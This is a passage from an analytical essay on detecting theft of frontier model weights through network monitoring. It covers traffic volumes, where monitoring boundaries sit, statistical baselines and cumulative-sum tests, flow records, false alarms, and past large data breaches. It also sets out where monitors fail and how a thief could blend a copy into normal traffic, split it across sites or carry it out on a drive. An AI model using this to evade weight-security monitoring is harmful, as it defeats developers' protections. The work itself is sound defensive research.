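The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. A theft that finishes early also reduces that time. If the lag stays where it is, a transfer that takes more than seven months would probably deliver cyber abilities that are already public.

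Other capabilities may have no such date. For example, if open developers deliberately kept their models from helping with biological weapons, a stolen model that could help would remain unusual for as long as they kept doing so. Stretching the transfer of that model's weights from one year to three would delay the harm by two years, but the weights would be just as dangerous when they arrived. To prevent the harm, defenders would have to notice the theft during those three years or slow the transfer so much that no intruder could finish it.

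## Where terabytes are ordinary traffic and where they are not

Much less data crosses the developer's network boundary than moves inside a training cluster. How much less depends on what the developer sells and on how many sites and models have their traffic counted together.

### Traffic inside the cluster

Training a large model takes thousands of chips. No single chip has enough memory for the whole model, so the developer usually splits each copy across a group of chips and trains many copies in parallel on different parts of the training data. After each batch, every group has its own gradient, a list of the corrections to each parameter calculated from that group's data. The groups then average their gradients so that all copies stay identical.

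A gradient has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 2 terabytes. If ten groups average their gradients with the common ring method, each sends about 3.6 terabytes at every step, and together they send 36 terabytes (own arithmetic). A step typically takes less than a minute, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

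The cluster also saves checkpoints, which contain everything the training software needs to resume, so that a hardware failure doesn't erase weeks of work. If each parameter takes 14 bytes, a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is 14 terabytes. Those 14 bytes are 2 for the weight itself, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for two running averages kept by the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights. Saving a checkpoint every hour produces 336 terabytes a day, or about 20,000 terabytes over a 60-day run (own arithmetic), though developers usually delete most of the older copies.

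Storage systems handled terabytes easily even in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published that year, reports that the storage behind Meta's training cluster could sustain 2 terabytes per second. At that rate, a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes seven seconds. Only 2 of the 14 terabytes are the 16-bit weights, so an alarm threshold set to the size of a whole checkpoint would be seven times too high to detect a copy of the weights alone.

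Loading a model onto inference servers moves the weights again. If a thousand groups of servers each load a 1.5-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3's, they read 1,500 terabytes in total (own arithmetic), and they must reload it after a restart. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs new weights far more often, because each round of attempts should use the latest version. Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that it could send a full update of Kimi K2, an earlier model with a trillion parameters, across its cluster in under 30 seconds.

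Most of this traffic stays on one site, but some may travel between sites. A developer may keep checkpoints at a second site in case of a fire at the first, and a 14-terabyte copy takes about 19 minutes over a 100-gigabit connection (own arithmetic). A developer may also train one model across several sites, which must exchange gradients throughout the run. If the defender draws the boundary around a single building, all the traffic between sites counts as outbound. The second premise would still hold, since someone could count every byte, but the third would fail because files as large as the weights would cross the boundary all day.

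### How much text leaves

Text takes up little space. In February 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, including the space, that is 0.6 terabytes, or a sixth of the 3.6 terabytes that Brown and colleagues assume for GPT-4 (own arithmetic). Rinberg and colleagues give an example in which the model and a day's output are each one terabyte.

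The companies now publish token counts, which have grown quickly. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI reported that its APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use its models, were handling more than 15 billion tokens per minute. Google's model APIs handled about 19 billion per minute in May, according to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), and about 22 billion in July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). By the next quarterly call, the figure had reached 32 billion, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. Across all its products, Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier.

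These counts include both the tokens that models read and the tokens they write, but only the written tokens have to leave the network. As Redwood Research points out in its post, prompts come from outside, so the inference servers never need to send them back.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) has the best public evidence on the split between prompt and output tokens. It analysed records of billions of requests made through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models from different companies. By late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 tokens of prompt and about 400 of output, so roughly one token in sixteen was output. Earlier averages were about 1,500 and 150, or one in eleven (own arithmetic). Prompts have grown faster than answers, mostly because programmers now give models large amounts of code to read, so total token counts overstate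 the growth in outbound data.

The next table applies the one-in-sixteen share to the published counts, at four bytes of text per token (own arithmetic).

| Service | Tokens processed per minute | Text sent out per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 15 billion | 5.4 TB |
| Google's APIs, May 2026 | 19 billion | 6.8 TB |
| Google's APIs, July 2026 | 22 billion | 7.9 TB |
| Google's APIs, third-quarter call | 32 billion | 11.5 TB |
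| All Google products, May 2026 | about 74 billion | 27 TB |

These are rough estimates. OpenRouter's customers write a lot of software, and people chatting with an assistant may give it shorter prompts, so output may make up a larger share of their tokens. But OpenRouter's output counts include reasoning tokens, the working a model produces before its answer, and a developer can keep those inside its network. Google's total is the least reliable basis for estimating traffic. When Google announced an earlier figure of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder objected that it mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of real usage.

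Packaging, by contrast, raises the estimates. A service that shows an answer while the model is still writing it sends many small messages, each with its own addresses and formatting, which a counter at the network boundary records along with the text. If a message adds 200 bytes of packaging to ten tokens, or 40 bytes, of text, the traffic is six times as large as the text (own arithmetic, with an assumed packaging size).

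Even not counting packaging, OpenAI's APIs would send out text equal in size to three or four copies of a 1.5-terabyte model every day, and Google's would send out nearly eight, by the latest count. In 2024, OpenAI's figure was a fraction of one copy. For the largest providers, the third premise can no longer depend on total text output being small compared with the weights.

### Lifetime output and the cheaper models

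Greenblatt predicted that a top model's lifetime output would be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and this can now be compared with real volumes. He reasoned that if users wanted vastly more tokens from a model than it had processed in training, the developer would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. He therefore expected the best model to process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in service as in training. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for spending a training budget efficiently, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model.

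OpenAI's APIs process that many tokens in about 22 hours. If one such model handled all of their traffic for 90 days, it would process 97 times its training data, which is at the top of Greenblatt's range. It would send out 486 terabytes of text, about 240 times the size of its weights at 16 bits (own arithmetic). Several models actually share the traffic, though the count also leaves out ChatGPT. Greenblatt's prediction looks about right, but at the end of his range least favourable to detection, where one stolen copy adds less than half a per cent to the total.

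Greenblatt limited the argument to a developer's best model. Developers train their cheaper models on far more data than the rule of thumb recommends, because the extra training lets a smaller model do the same work at lower cost. They then use these models for a huge number of routine requests. A cheaper model therefore has a small file and heavy traffic, which is the worst combination for a defender who relies on size. This matters for models below the flagship that still need strict security, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

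### Images, audio and video

Other media take up far more space than text. Google launched its image generator, Nano Banana, in August 2025. By around the time of the company's May 2026 conference, about 270 days later, people had used it to make more than 50 billion images, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. At an assumed one megabyte per image, that averages 185 terabytes a day, about seven times the estimate for all of Google's text (own arithmetic).

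Google also puts a hidden mark called SynthID into media that its models generate. By May 2026 it had marked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026) on the Polish site Spider's Web. At 64 kilobits per second, a modest rate for speech, the audio alone comes to about 15,000 terabytes, or 10,000 copies of a 1.5-terabyte model. Video takes more data per second. An eight-second clip at 10 megabits per second takes 10 megabytes, the same as 2.5 million tokens of text (own arithmetic).

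If image and video traffic crosses the same network boundary as a text model's traffic, the text model's weights would be a tiny part of the daily total. A developer can avoid this by running image and video generators on separate servers and counting their traffic separately. This doesn't work when one model produces both text and video, because the heavy traffic then comes from the same machines that hold the weights.

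### How the choice of boundary changes the ratio

A company's total output is the least helpful number for a defender, because no single cable carries all of it. Suppose OpenAI's 5.4 terabytes a day came equally from ten sites, and the model a defender wants to protect accounted for a fifth of the traffic at each. The ten sites and the one-fifth share are invented, since OpenAI doesn't publish the real numbers. The table shows how much a theft of 1.5 terabytes through one site would add to normal traffic at different boundaries, with Google's text and images for comparison (own arithmetic).

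| What the counter covers | Normal traffic per day | Theft in one day adds | Theft over 100 days adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's text and images together | 212 TB | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| All text from OpenAI's APIs | 5.4 TB | 28% | 0.3% |
| Text from one of ten sites | 0.54 TB | 280% | 2.8% |
| Text from one model at one site | 0.11 TB | 1,400% | 14% |

The same theft can be invisible or obvious, depending on where traffic is measured and over how long. At the narrowest boundary, the weights are as large as two weeks of normal output. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a protected model is much larger than its outputs, which holds there for any single day but not over months. The assumption is also weaker for a smaller copy, because 130 gigabytes taken over 100 days would add about 1.2 per cent to the traffic of one model at one site.

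Counting each site's traffic separately helps less against an intruder who has broken into all of them. Taking a tenth of the weights from each site in one day would add 28 per cent to each site's traffic, the same increase as for the service as a whole. But the intruder would have to compromise all ten sites unnoticed, which is much harder than compromising one.

A defender can also divide the traffic by recipient. Google says more than 375 of its cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026. With the same one-in-sixteen share, a customer at that threshold receives about 250 gigabytes of text a year, or 0.7 gigabytes a day (own arithmetic). Some customers must be well above the threshold, but a terabyte of answers sent to one account in a day would still be about 1,500 times the daily amount for a customer at the threshold.

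### Logs, backups and research data

Besides answers to users, a developer may send logs of requests out of the environment holding the weights. Developers keep these logs to investigate misuse and fix faults, and the volume sent out depends on where they write them. Redwood Research's post describes an inner data centre that holds the weights and an outer one that deals with users. The outer one already has every prompt, so it can log prompts without the inner one sending them. For convenience, engineers might instead have the inference servers send complete records of each request to a central store outside. The outbound traffic would then include all the prompts, and for OpenAI's APIs it would rise sixteenfold, from 5.4 to about 86 terabytes a day (own arithmetic).

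Research traffic is harder to predict. A researcher who wants to understand how a model works may save its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. If each layer passes on 8,192 numbers at 16 bits, one token produces 16 kilobytes of activations per layer. Saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens takes 16 terabytes (own arithmetic). One experiment could send out ten times as much data as a theft of the weights, without the security team knowing in advance which day it would happen.

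Greenblatt proposes putting researchers' machines in an intermediate data centre next to the inner one, with its own restrictions on what may leave. Large experiments then stay within the local network. He expects the remaining administrative traffic, such as engineers logging in remotely, to be tiny. However, the intermediate data centre still receives a lot of bulk data from the inner one, so the background traffic is much noisier at the counter between the two than at the counter facing the outside world. Backups that include checkpoints raise a similar problem because they contain the weights.

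### The developer's own shipments of weights

Stolen weights are hardest to notice among the developer's authorised transfers of weights to other sites. A company that trains a model in one place and serves it from many has to send out complete copies. If it sends a 1.5-terabyte file to 20 sites on the day of a release, 30 terabytes of weights leave legitimately. A stolen twenty-first copy would look exactly like the others, unlike an unusually large answer to a user, and would add 5 per cent to the day's transfers (own arithmetic).

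A defender can compare text traffic with what is normal, because answers are short, follow requests, and go to many users in small pieces. But a stolen copy of the weights has the same contents as an authorised one, and can have the same size, speed and starting point. Inspecting the contents doesn't help anyway if the developer encrypts weights in transit, as it should, because encrypted data looks random. The two transfers differ only in whether someone authorised them and where they go.

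Checking a transfer's destination works well when a developer sends weights to a few data centers it owns. It works less well for rented sites, because a large cloud company serves many thousands of customers from its network. Knowing that a file went to that company doesn't show which customer received it, so the defender needs a record that ties each transfer to a particular account or machine.

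Checking authorisation means comparing every large transfer with a list of approved transfers. This catches an intruder who can copy files but can't change the list. It misses theft by someone who has taken over the approval system, or by an employee who can approve a transfer alone, because the stolen files would leave in a transfer that is on the list. Requiring approval from two people on separate systems would make this kind of theft harder, but it would also slow down every release.

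Developers could also take authorised shipments off the network. Thiergart and colleagues require this for transfers above their outbound limit, and Greenblatt suggests it for moving a finished model from a training site to an inference site. He describes the weights as very valuable but physically tiny. A courier who carries a 14-terabyte checkpoint between sites in ten hours moves it at an average of 3.1 gigabits per second (own arithmetic). That is fast enough for releases and backups, but not for gradients that the sites have to exchange every few seconds.

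No legitimate transfer on the network would then contain a complete set of weights, so a defender could treat any file of that size as an incident. A developer that ships weights over the network every week gives up much of this advantage, even if its users receive little text. How a developer moves its own copies may therefore matter more to the third premise than the volume of its public traffic, which the developer can at least divide into smaller and more regular streams.

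### Routes that a network counter does not cover

The second premise fails completely if the weights leave some other way. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on a portable drive the size of a matchbox, which a person can carry out of the building. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with a single entrance that lets nothing out except people and scans everyone who leaves. Staff would work in groups of five and watch one another. He concedes that a scanner might miss a storage device without metal in it, and expects the searches mainly to force thieves to use more exotic methods. An intruder could also signal through the timing of messages, which a count of bytes doesn't record, though he thinks defenders could keep the amount of data lost this way negligible. Drives are the more serious gap, because a person can take out the whole file in one trip, at any precision, without adding to the outbound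 traffic.

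## What traffic baselines and per-connection monitoring can detect

Even if a counter records the stolen bytes, the theft succeeds unless someone notices them in time. Anthropic writes that its security systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that weights are being stolen. To recognize unusual use, a developer needs a baseline, a record of how much traffic is normal and how much it varies. Without a hard limit on outbound data, the fourth premise depends on how well the developer can use that baseline to tell theft from ordinary variation.

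### Building a baseline and setting a threshold

The simplest baseline consists of two numbers taken from past traffic. One is the average daily volume and the other is the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average. The defender then converts each new day's traffic into

deviations from normal = (today's traffic − average) ÷ standard deviation

and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. If daily totals follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, an innocent day lands more than three deviations above average about once in 740 days.

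A theft that adds exactly three standard deviations to a day's traffic sets off this alarm only half the time, because on the other half of days ordinary traffic is below average and the total stays under the threshold. Lowering the threshold from three standard deviations to two catches the same theft 84 per cent of the time, but the alarm goes off 17 times as often on days without a theft (own arithmetic).

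Traffic also varies by time of day. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of language models in commercial service, found that demand peaks in the afternoon and drops sharply in the early morning. If a baseline doesn't account for the hour, this daily swing is counted as random variation, so the deviation is too large and the alarm is too insensitive. A better baseline compares traffic at 4 a.m. on a Sunday with traffic at 4 a.m. on earlier Sundays.

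*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a preprint, simulates attacks on a large cloud company's systems, including theft of model weights. The detectors that kept false alarms to a workable number missed 39 cases of bulk copying. Adding baselines for each hour of the day caught 29 of them with no extra false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour caught 24 and raised ten false alarms, all caused by nightly backups, when backup traffic runs at about 30 times its daytime level. For bulk copying between data centres, the hourly baselines caught 7 of 14 cases and the others caught 2. Canale wrote both kinds of baseline after seeing which thefts the detectors had missed, so they were aimed at a known gap.

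Growth is harder to allow for than daily cycles. The latest rise in Google's API traffic works out at roughly 0.4 per cent a day. At that rate, a site that sends 10 terabytes a day would send about 40 gigabytes more each day than the day before, so within three days its daily traffic would legitimately grow by more than 0.1 terabytes (own arithmetic). The baseline therefore has to include a trend, and any error in estimating it can look like a theft or conceal one.

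Traffic from a prolonged theft can also become part of the baseline. If the developer recalculates the average every day from the previous two weeks, a steady excess counts as normal after two weeks. The developer can guard against this by also keeping an older baseline, corrected for known growth.

### Counting the same theft at different levels

Suppose a site sends 10 terabytes a day with a standard deviation of 0.5 terabytes, and an intruder takes another 0.1 terabytes a day (invented numbers). The extra traffic is 0.2 deviations, well within ordinary variation. Averaging over several days helps, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. Over n independent days, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5 ÷ √n terabytes, so the excess reaches three deviations when

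0.1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ √n) = 3, which gives n = 225 days

A one-terabyte copy is complete on day 10, when the average is only 0.6 standard deviations above normal. The 225-day estimate is optimistic because the excess has only just reached the threshold by then, so the chance of an alarm is 50 per cent. Busy days also tend to follow busy days. If traffic on consecutive days has a correlation of 0.5, fading steadily over longer gaps, the defender needs about three times as long (own arithmetic). By then, a service growing as fast as Google's would have several times its original traffic.

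Now suppose the intruder takes all the data through one server that normally sends 20 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes. The same 100 extra gigabytes would put the server's traffic 50 standard deviations above its average, which would exceed almost any alert threshold on the first day.

Measuring traffic by recipient can be just as revealing. Even a customer that processes a trillion tokens a year probably receives less than a gigabyte of text a day, and the baseline for an address that the servers have never contacted is zero.

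The site total is still worth watching in case the intruder spreads the theft over many servers. Account counters record nothing if the data bypasses the service customers use. A defender therefore needs counts by site, server, destination and account, with an alarm on each.

In a peer-reviewed study, *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (2016), Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues tested the value of counting each machine's traffic separately. They collected five months of traffic records from an organisation with about 10,000 computers. To each day's records, they added simulated thefts of 50 megabytes to 10 gigabytes from machines ranging from quiet to very busy.

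They then compared two ways of ranking the machines for an analyst to check. The common way sorts machines by bytes uploaded. Their own method compares each machine's bytes, connections and number of destinations with its previous 14 days and with all the other machines. The table gives the median rank of the machine with the theft, where 1 is the most suspicious.

| Machine with the theft | 500 MB, sorted by bytes | 500 MB, their method | 10 GB, sorted by bytes | 10 GB, their method |
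|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median uploader | 53.5 | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Uploads more than 95% of machines | 51 | 48.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Uploads more than 99% of machines | 26.5 | 36.5 | 5 | 7 |

Comparing a machine's traffic with its own history made detection much better for ordinary computers, barely better for busy ones, and worse for the busiest. This is discouraging for AI developers because an inference server sends data all day.

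Marchetti and colleagues also claim that their method would always detect a theft of 500 megabytes a day if analysts checked 50 machines daily. Their figures don't support "always", because the theft from a busy machine had a median rank of 48.5, meaning it ranked 49th or lower on about half the days. They also judged each simulated theft on a single day, so they didn't test whether a small excess becomes easier to find when it continues for weeks.

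### Adding up small excesses

Cumulative-sum tests are designed for an excess that is small but persistent. The defender keeps a running total and updates it each day:

new total = old total + today's deviations from normal − allowance

If the result is negative, the total resets to zero, and if it exceeds a set limit, an alarm goes off. The allowance is usually half the excess the defender wants to detect. On days without exfiltration, the average change is negative, so the total keeps returning to zero, but a persistent excess makes it climb.

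For the site in the example, the excess is 0.2 deviations, so the allowance is 0.1 and the total rises by an average of 0.1 a day during a theft. With a limit of about 13.5, the test produces a false alarm every 740 days on average, the same rate as a daily three-deviation alarm. The table compares the two tests at that rate, with the allowance adjusted for each excess (own calculation using a standard approximation, assuming independent days and normally distributed traffic).

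| Extra traffic per day | Average wait, three-deviation alarm | Average wait, cumulative-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 deviations | 391 days | 99 days |
| 0.5 deviations | 161 days | 29 days |
| 1 deviation | 44 days | 10 days |

The cumulative-sum test is roughly four to six times as fast. It also takes less time than the simple average, 99 days instead of 225, mainly because it tolerates more false alarms. Over 225 days without a theft, it has about a one-in-four chance of raising a false alarm, compared with about one in 740 for a single check of the average. But 99 days is still far too late for a copy that is complete on day 10. In this example, counting traffic by server helps much more than using a better test on the site total.

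Experiments with other kinds of evidence support combining weak signals over time, within limits. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) looks for data hidden in requests to DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It examines six hours of requests at a time, so it can detect the theft of as few as ten credit card numbers over that period.

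In Canale's simulation, some attacks left three faint signs on the same person or service a few hours apart. A detector that added up such signs found 70 per cent of these groups, while one that matched single events against known attack patterns found 25 per cent. But when Canale increased the half-life of old suspicions from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from about 10 a day to 120. He concludes that slow attacks need a separate detector that looks back over a longer period. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, apply the same principle to the model's answers, a method that belongs with output checks.

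### What flow records contain, and what encryption hides

Most of these counts come from flow records. A flow record summarises one connection by listing which two devices communicated, when, and how many bytes each sent. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), a public collection from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such records work equally well for encrypted traffic, because they never include the content. The records are also small. The network that Marchetti and colleagues studied produced about 140 million a day, which took up 1.7 gigabytes. A year of them would fill about 0.6 terabytes, so a long history is cheap to store.

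Busy routers often examine only a sample of packets, the small pieces in which networks carry data. Sampling still gives accurate estimates of the size of large transfers. If a router samples one packet in 1,000, a transfer of 100 gigabytes in packets of 1,500 bytes produces about 67,000 samples, enough to estimate its size to within one per cent. But a connection of only 100 packets will be missed entirely 90 per cent of the time (own arithmetic), so sampled records are a poor basis for alarms about new connections.

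Canale found much the same for connections between a company's internal services. When the simulated system counted every call in five-minute totals, the detector found all 23 cases in which a service called another for the first time. When the system instead kept detailed records of one call in 1,024, the detector found 19, only one more than without such records, and the records took up far more space than the totals.

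An alarm for new destinations is useful only if new destinations are rare, and on an ordinary corporate network they aren't. Marchetti and colleagues counted about two million outside addresses that one organisation's computers contacted exactly once in a single day, many of them belonging to cloud companies. They reject exempting cloud addresses from the alarm because anyone can rent one.

Connection monitoring works much better for an inference server that communicates only with a gateway, a separate machine that handles the connections to users. The server has a short list of permitted contacts, so a connection to anything else deserves immediate attention. The gateway has new users all the time, so the defender has to count traffic by account there.

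Connection length is another possible warning sign, because sending a terabyte often takes hours, but it too needs a baseline for each machine. Powell (2019) grouped traffic by outside system in *Malicious Overtones*, a study at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The median exchange with an outside system lasted 147 hours on an email gateway and about 50 minutes on a web server. An alarm for anything longer than a day would go off constantly on the email gateway.

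*Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the field, lists encryption and the resemblance between stolen data and normal traffic as main obstacles to detection. Even when a transfer is encrypted, its size and timing remain visible, and its endpoints normally do too.

*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested whether these remaining clues can still reveal theft when the destination is hidden as well. I2P hides the destination by passing encrypted traffic through a chain of other computers. Using only statistics such as size and timing, the detector caught 93 per cent of 2,519 file transfers that stood in for theft, but it also wrongly flagged about one in eight ordinary browsing sessions.

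The study's other result is more useful to a developer. Recognising that a connection used I2P at all was much easier. 99.7 per cent of I2P connections were caught, and 0.006 per cent of other traffic was wrongly flagged. An inference server has no legitimate reason to use an anonymity network, so the defender wouldn't need to work out what the connection carried.

### The cost of false alarms

Each test produces few false alarms, but a large company runs many tests. A developer that checks 1,000 servers once a day, with an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, can expect 1.35 false alarms a day. Checking three measures on each server every hour would raise that to 97 a day (own arithmetic).

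These numbers are probably too low because they assume a normal distribution. Marchetti and colleagues found that a few machines uploaded far more than the rest, and that the numbers of connections and destinations were just as uneven. They concluded that no single threshold would work for such data. Giving each server its own baseline avoids part of the problem, but a single server can also have rare days of extreme traffic.

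Real thefts are also extremely rare. At 1.35 false alarms a day, a team investigates almost 500 a year. If one real theft occurs that year and the detector catches it, about one alarm in 500 is genuine (own arithmetic). An analyst who has closed the previous 400 as harmless may well close that one too.

*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) reports a trial on real traffic with its detector set to accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector raised 17 alerts. Fifteen were false, which was fewer than for any of the methods it was compared with. One of the two correct alerts pointed to a security company's service for simulating data theft.

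More servers make attacks harder to detect, even if the software can keep up. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, one of the better detectors went from finding 62 per cent of attacks to 32 per cent. To limit the analysts' workload, the detector was still allowed only ten false alarms a day, but there was ten times as much innocent activity that could trigger them.

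Where the signal is strong, raising the threshold reduces false alarms without missing the theft. At four standard deviations, daily checks on 1,000 servers would produce about one false alarm a month, and the theft from a single server in the example would still exceed the threshold by a wide margin. This doesn't work for the site total, because the signal there is already weak.

### How detectors perform on busy servers

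Powell's study comes closest of these evaluations to the situation of an AI company that serves the public, because it tested the same detector on three kinds of machine. The detector learned what was normal for each machine's exchanges with outside systems, using only the bytes sent and received over time. Powell then simulated thefts with different patterns and set the detector to wrongly flag 2 per cent of normal exchanges.

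Many of the artificial thefts had volumes that looked normal. On an office workstation, the timing of the traffic still revealed roughly 80 to 85 per cent of these. On the email gateway, it revealed 45 to 72 per cent, depending on the pattern. On a busy public web server, the detector caught about half of the simplest thefts, and its timing tests caught only about 20 per cent of the irregular ones that the volume tests had missed.

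Even the 2 per cent false-alarm rate would be hard to manage. The web server had 24,964 exchanges in two weeks, so at that rate a detector would raise about 36 false alarms a day for this one machine (own arithmetic).

Powell concludes that it is too late to detect theft reliably once the data has reached a server like this. He recommends monitoring the internal connections from the systems that store valuable data to the public-facing servers. An AI developer can do this if it separates its inference servers from the gateway and counts the bytes that pass between them. If the inference servers face the internet directly, the same machines store the weights and send the heavy traffic, so there is no quieter internal connection to monitor.

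Detectors also do much better against attacks that their designers had in mind. Canale's recommended system found 88 per cent of attacks of the types used to tune it, but only 17 per cent of attacks of types added later. On real login records from Los Alamos, where analysts knew which activity came from a staged attack, the systems Canale tested produced only one correct alert when false alarms were kept to a workable number. Those records came from a single source, so the systems couldn't combine evidence as they were built to do, but the result is still a reason not to take the simulated figures at face value.

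None of these evaluations used traffic from an AI training cluster or an inference service. Powell and Marchetti et al. both added simulated thefts to real office and server traffic, but these thefts were far smaller than a complete set of frontier weights. Canale included weight theft, but in a fictional company with 166 production machines. The published detection rates are therefore better evidence of what makes detection hard than of how likely a developer is to catch a theft.

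### Whether inference servers are easier to monitor

AI traffic may be more regular than the traffic in those studies. Like Rinberg and colleagues, Brown and colleagues consider inference servers predictable because their job is narrow, and they expect simple checks on outgoing packets to reveal anomalies. But they also warn that the computing resources used for inference vary a great deal, and that theft could be hidden by normal fluctuations.

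Measurements of demand support the warning. *DualScale* (2026) examined a week of requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and found large fluctuations over seconds, minutes and hours. Some of this variation came from the daily cycle, which an hourly baseline can allow for. *Prism* (2025) found less regular demand in records from two smaller inference companies, Hyperbolic and Novita AI, and calls the request rate at any given time highly unpredictable. For many of the companies' models, the standard deviation of hourly requests was larger than the average. In the invented example, the site's daily standard deviation was only 5 per cent of the average.

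These companies host many models, including some with so few users that demand can jump when one customer starts a large job. Traffic to a leading developer's main model is probably steadier, because it has so many users that their individual habits largely cancel out. A product launch or an outage at a competitor would still affect everyone at once.

Brown and colleagues' two statements are compatible because one describes the kind of work a server does and the other describes the amount. A defender can use the first to correct for the second. If the developer knows how many tokens it delivered, it can predict how many bytes should have left and compare that with how many did, instead of judging the raw total. Heavy demand then doesn't set off an alarm, because it raises both numbers.

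Accounting for token counts could make the theft much faster to detect. The site in the example could consist of 500 servers that each send 20 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes. If the servers varied independently, the site's standard deviation would be only about 45 gigabytes (2 × √500). The actual figure is 500 gigabytes because the servers are busy at the same times. If token counts explained all of this shared variation, the stolen 0.1 terabytes a day would equal 2.2 standard deviations, and the average would pass three standard deviations after two days instead of 225 (own arithmetic).

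No real prediction would be that accurate, because the number of bytes per token depends on the language, the packaging of each message and whether the answer includes images. The token count must also come from a machine that the intruder doesn't control, such as the system that bills customers. Otherwise the intruder could falsify both sides of the comparison.

Outside researchers have had little opportunity to test such a baseline. According to *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), some public records of requests to language models contain only samples, some omit user identifiers, and others are synthetic. The study uses a long-running production record with anonymous identifiers, which would help show how steady each account's demand is. Testing for theft would also require a matching count of the bytes that crossed the network boundary, and the developers and cloud companies that run these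 services are the ones who could collect it.

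## What past large data thefts show

Most published tests of traffic monitoring use artificial thefts, planted by people who know what they are looking for. In a real theft, someone has to notice during ordinary work. An official inquiry, a court filing or the victim's review describes what people noticed first in six large thefts between 2016 and 2025, and the volume of outgoing data was the first sign in only one.

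The earliest case is the loss of the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began to publish in 2017 under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) gives the results of an internal investigation. *Data Protection* (2018), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, covers the theft of consumer records from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers* gives the police findings on a long theft from South Korea's court network. The record on the Australian health insurer Medibank consists of allegations that the country's privacy regulator made in court, quoted in Lawyers Weekly's *Court filing reveals how Medibank data breach unfolded*. *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) is the British Library's review of its own case. The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer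 data breach* (2025) reports the government's findings on SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator.

| Victim | Data taken | Duration | Route out | Monitoring | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 2016 | 180 GB to 34 TB | Unknown | An employee; no effective controls on removable drives | None of user activity | WikiLeaks' announcement, about a year later |
| Equifax, 2017 | Records of at least 145.5 million people; no byte count | 76 days | Encrypted web traffic, in small amounts | Traffic inspection that had stopped working | Strange commands, seen once inspection resumed |
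| South Korean courts, 2021–23 | 1,014 GB | Up to 25 months | Internet, to eight outside servers | Antivirus software | Antivirus software found the intruders' program |
| Medibank, 2022 (alleged) | 520 GB | Up to 7 weeks | Network | Security software whose early alerts nobody followed up | A later alert about changed files |
| British Library, 2023 | About 600 GB | 440 GB in one night | Internet | Intrusion monitoring; internet provider recorded traffic | Staff could not log in |
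| SK Telecom, 2025 | 9.82 GB | One day | Internet | Intrusion detection whose logs nobody reviewed | Unusually large outbound traffic |

### Transfers as large as a model

Jisc, the British Library's internet provider, monitors how data moves across its network. It had a record of 440 gigabytes, an unusually high volume, leaving the Library at 1.30 a.m. on Saturday 28 October 2023. But according to the British Library, Jisc identified this traffic only after the Library had raised the alarm. The Library did so because the attackers had also encrypted or destroyed many of its servers, and at 7.35 a.m. a member of its technology team couldn't get into the network.

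If the attackers had only copied the files, the first sign would probably have been a ransom demand. The South Korean company LocknLock, for example, missed unusual traffic during two thefts in 2024 and learned of them only when the hacker tried to blackmail it, according to the PIPC, the country's privacy regulator.

The 440 gigabytes taken from the British Library is about 100 gigabytes more than a complete copy of Mistral Large 3 at 4 bits per parameter. Even if the transfer had continued until staff noticed the attack six hours later, it would have averaged about 160 megabits per second (own arithmetic). The theft was therefore visible in principle, but stopping it would have required someone watching Jisc's records in the early hours of a Saturday, or a system that cut the connection automatically.

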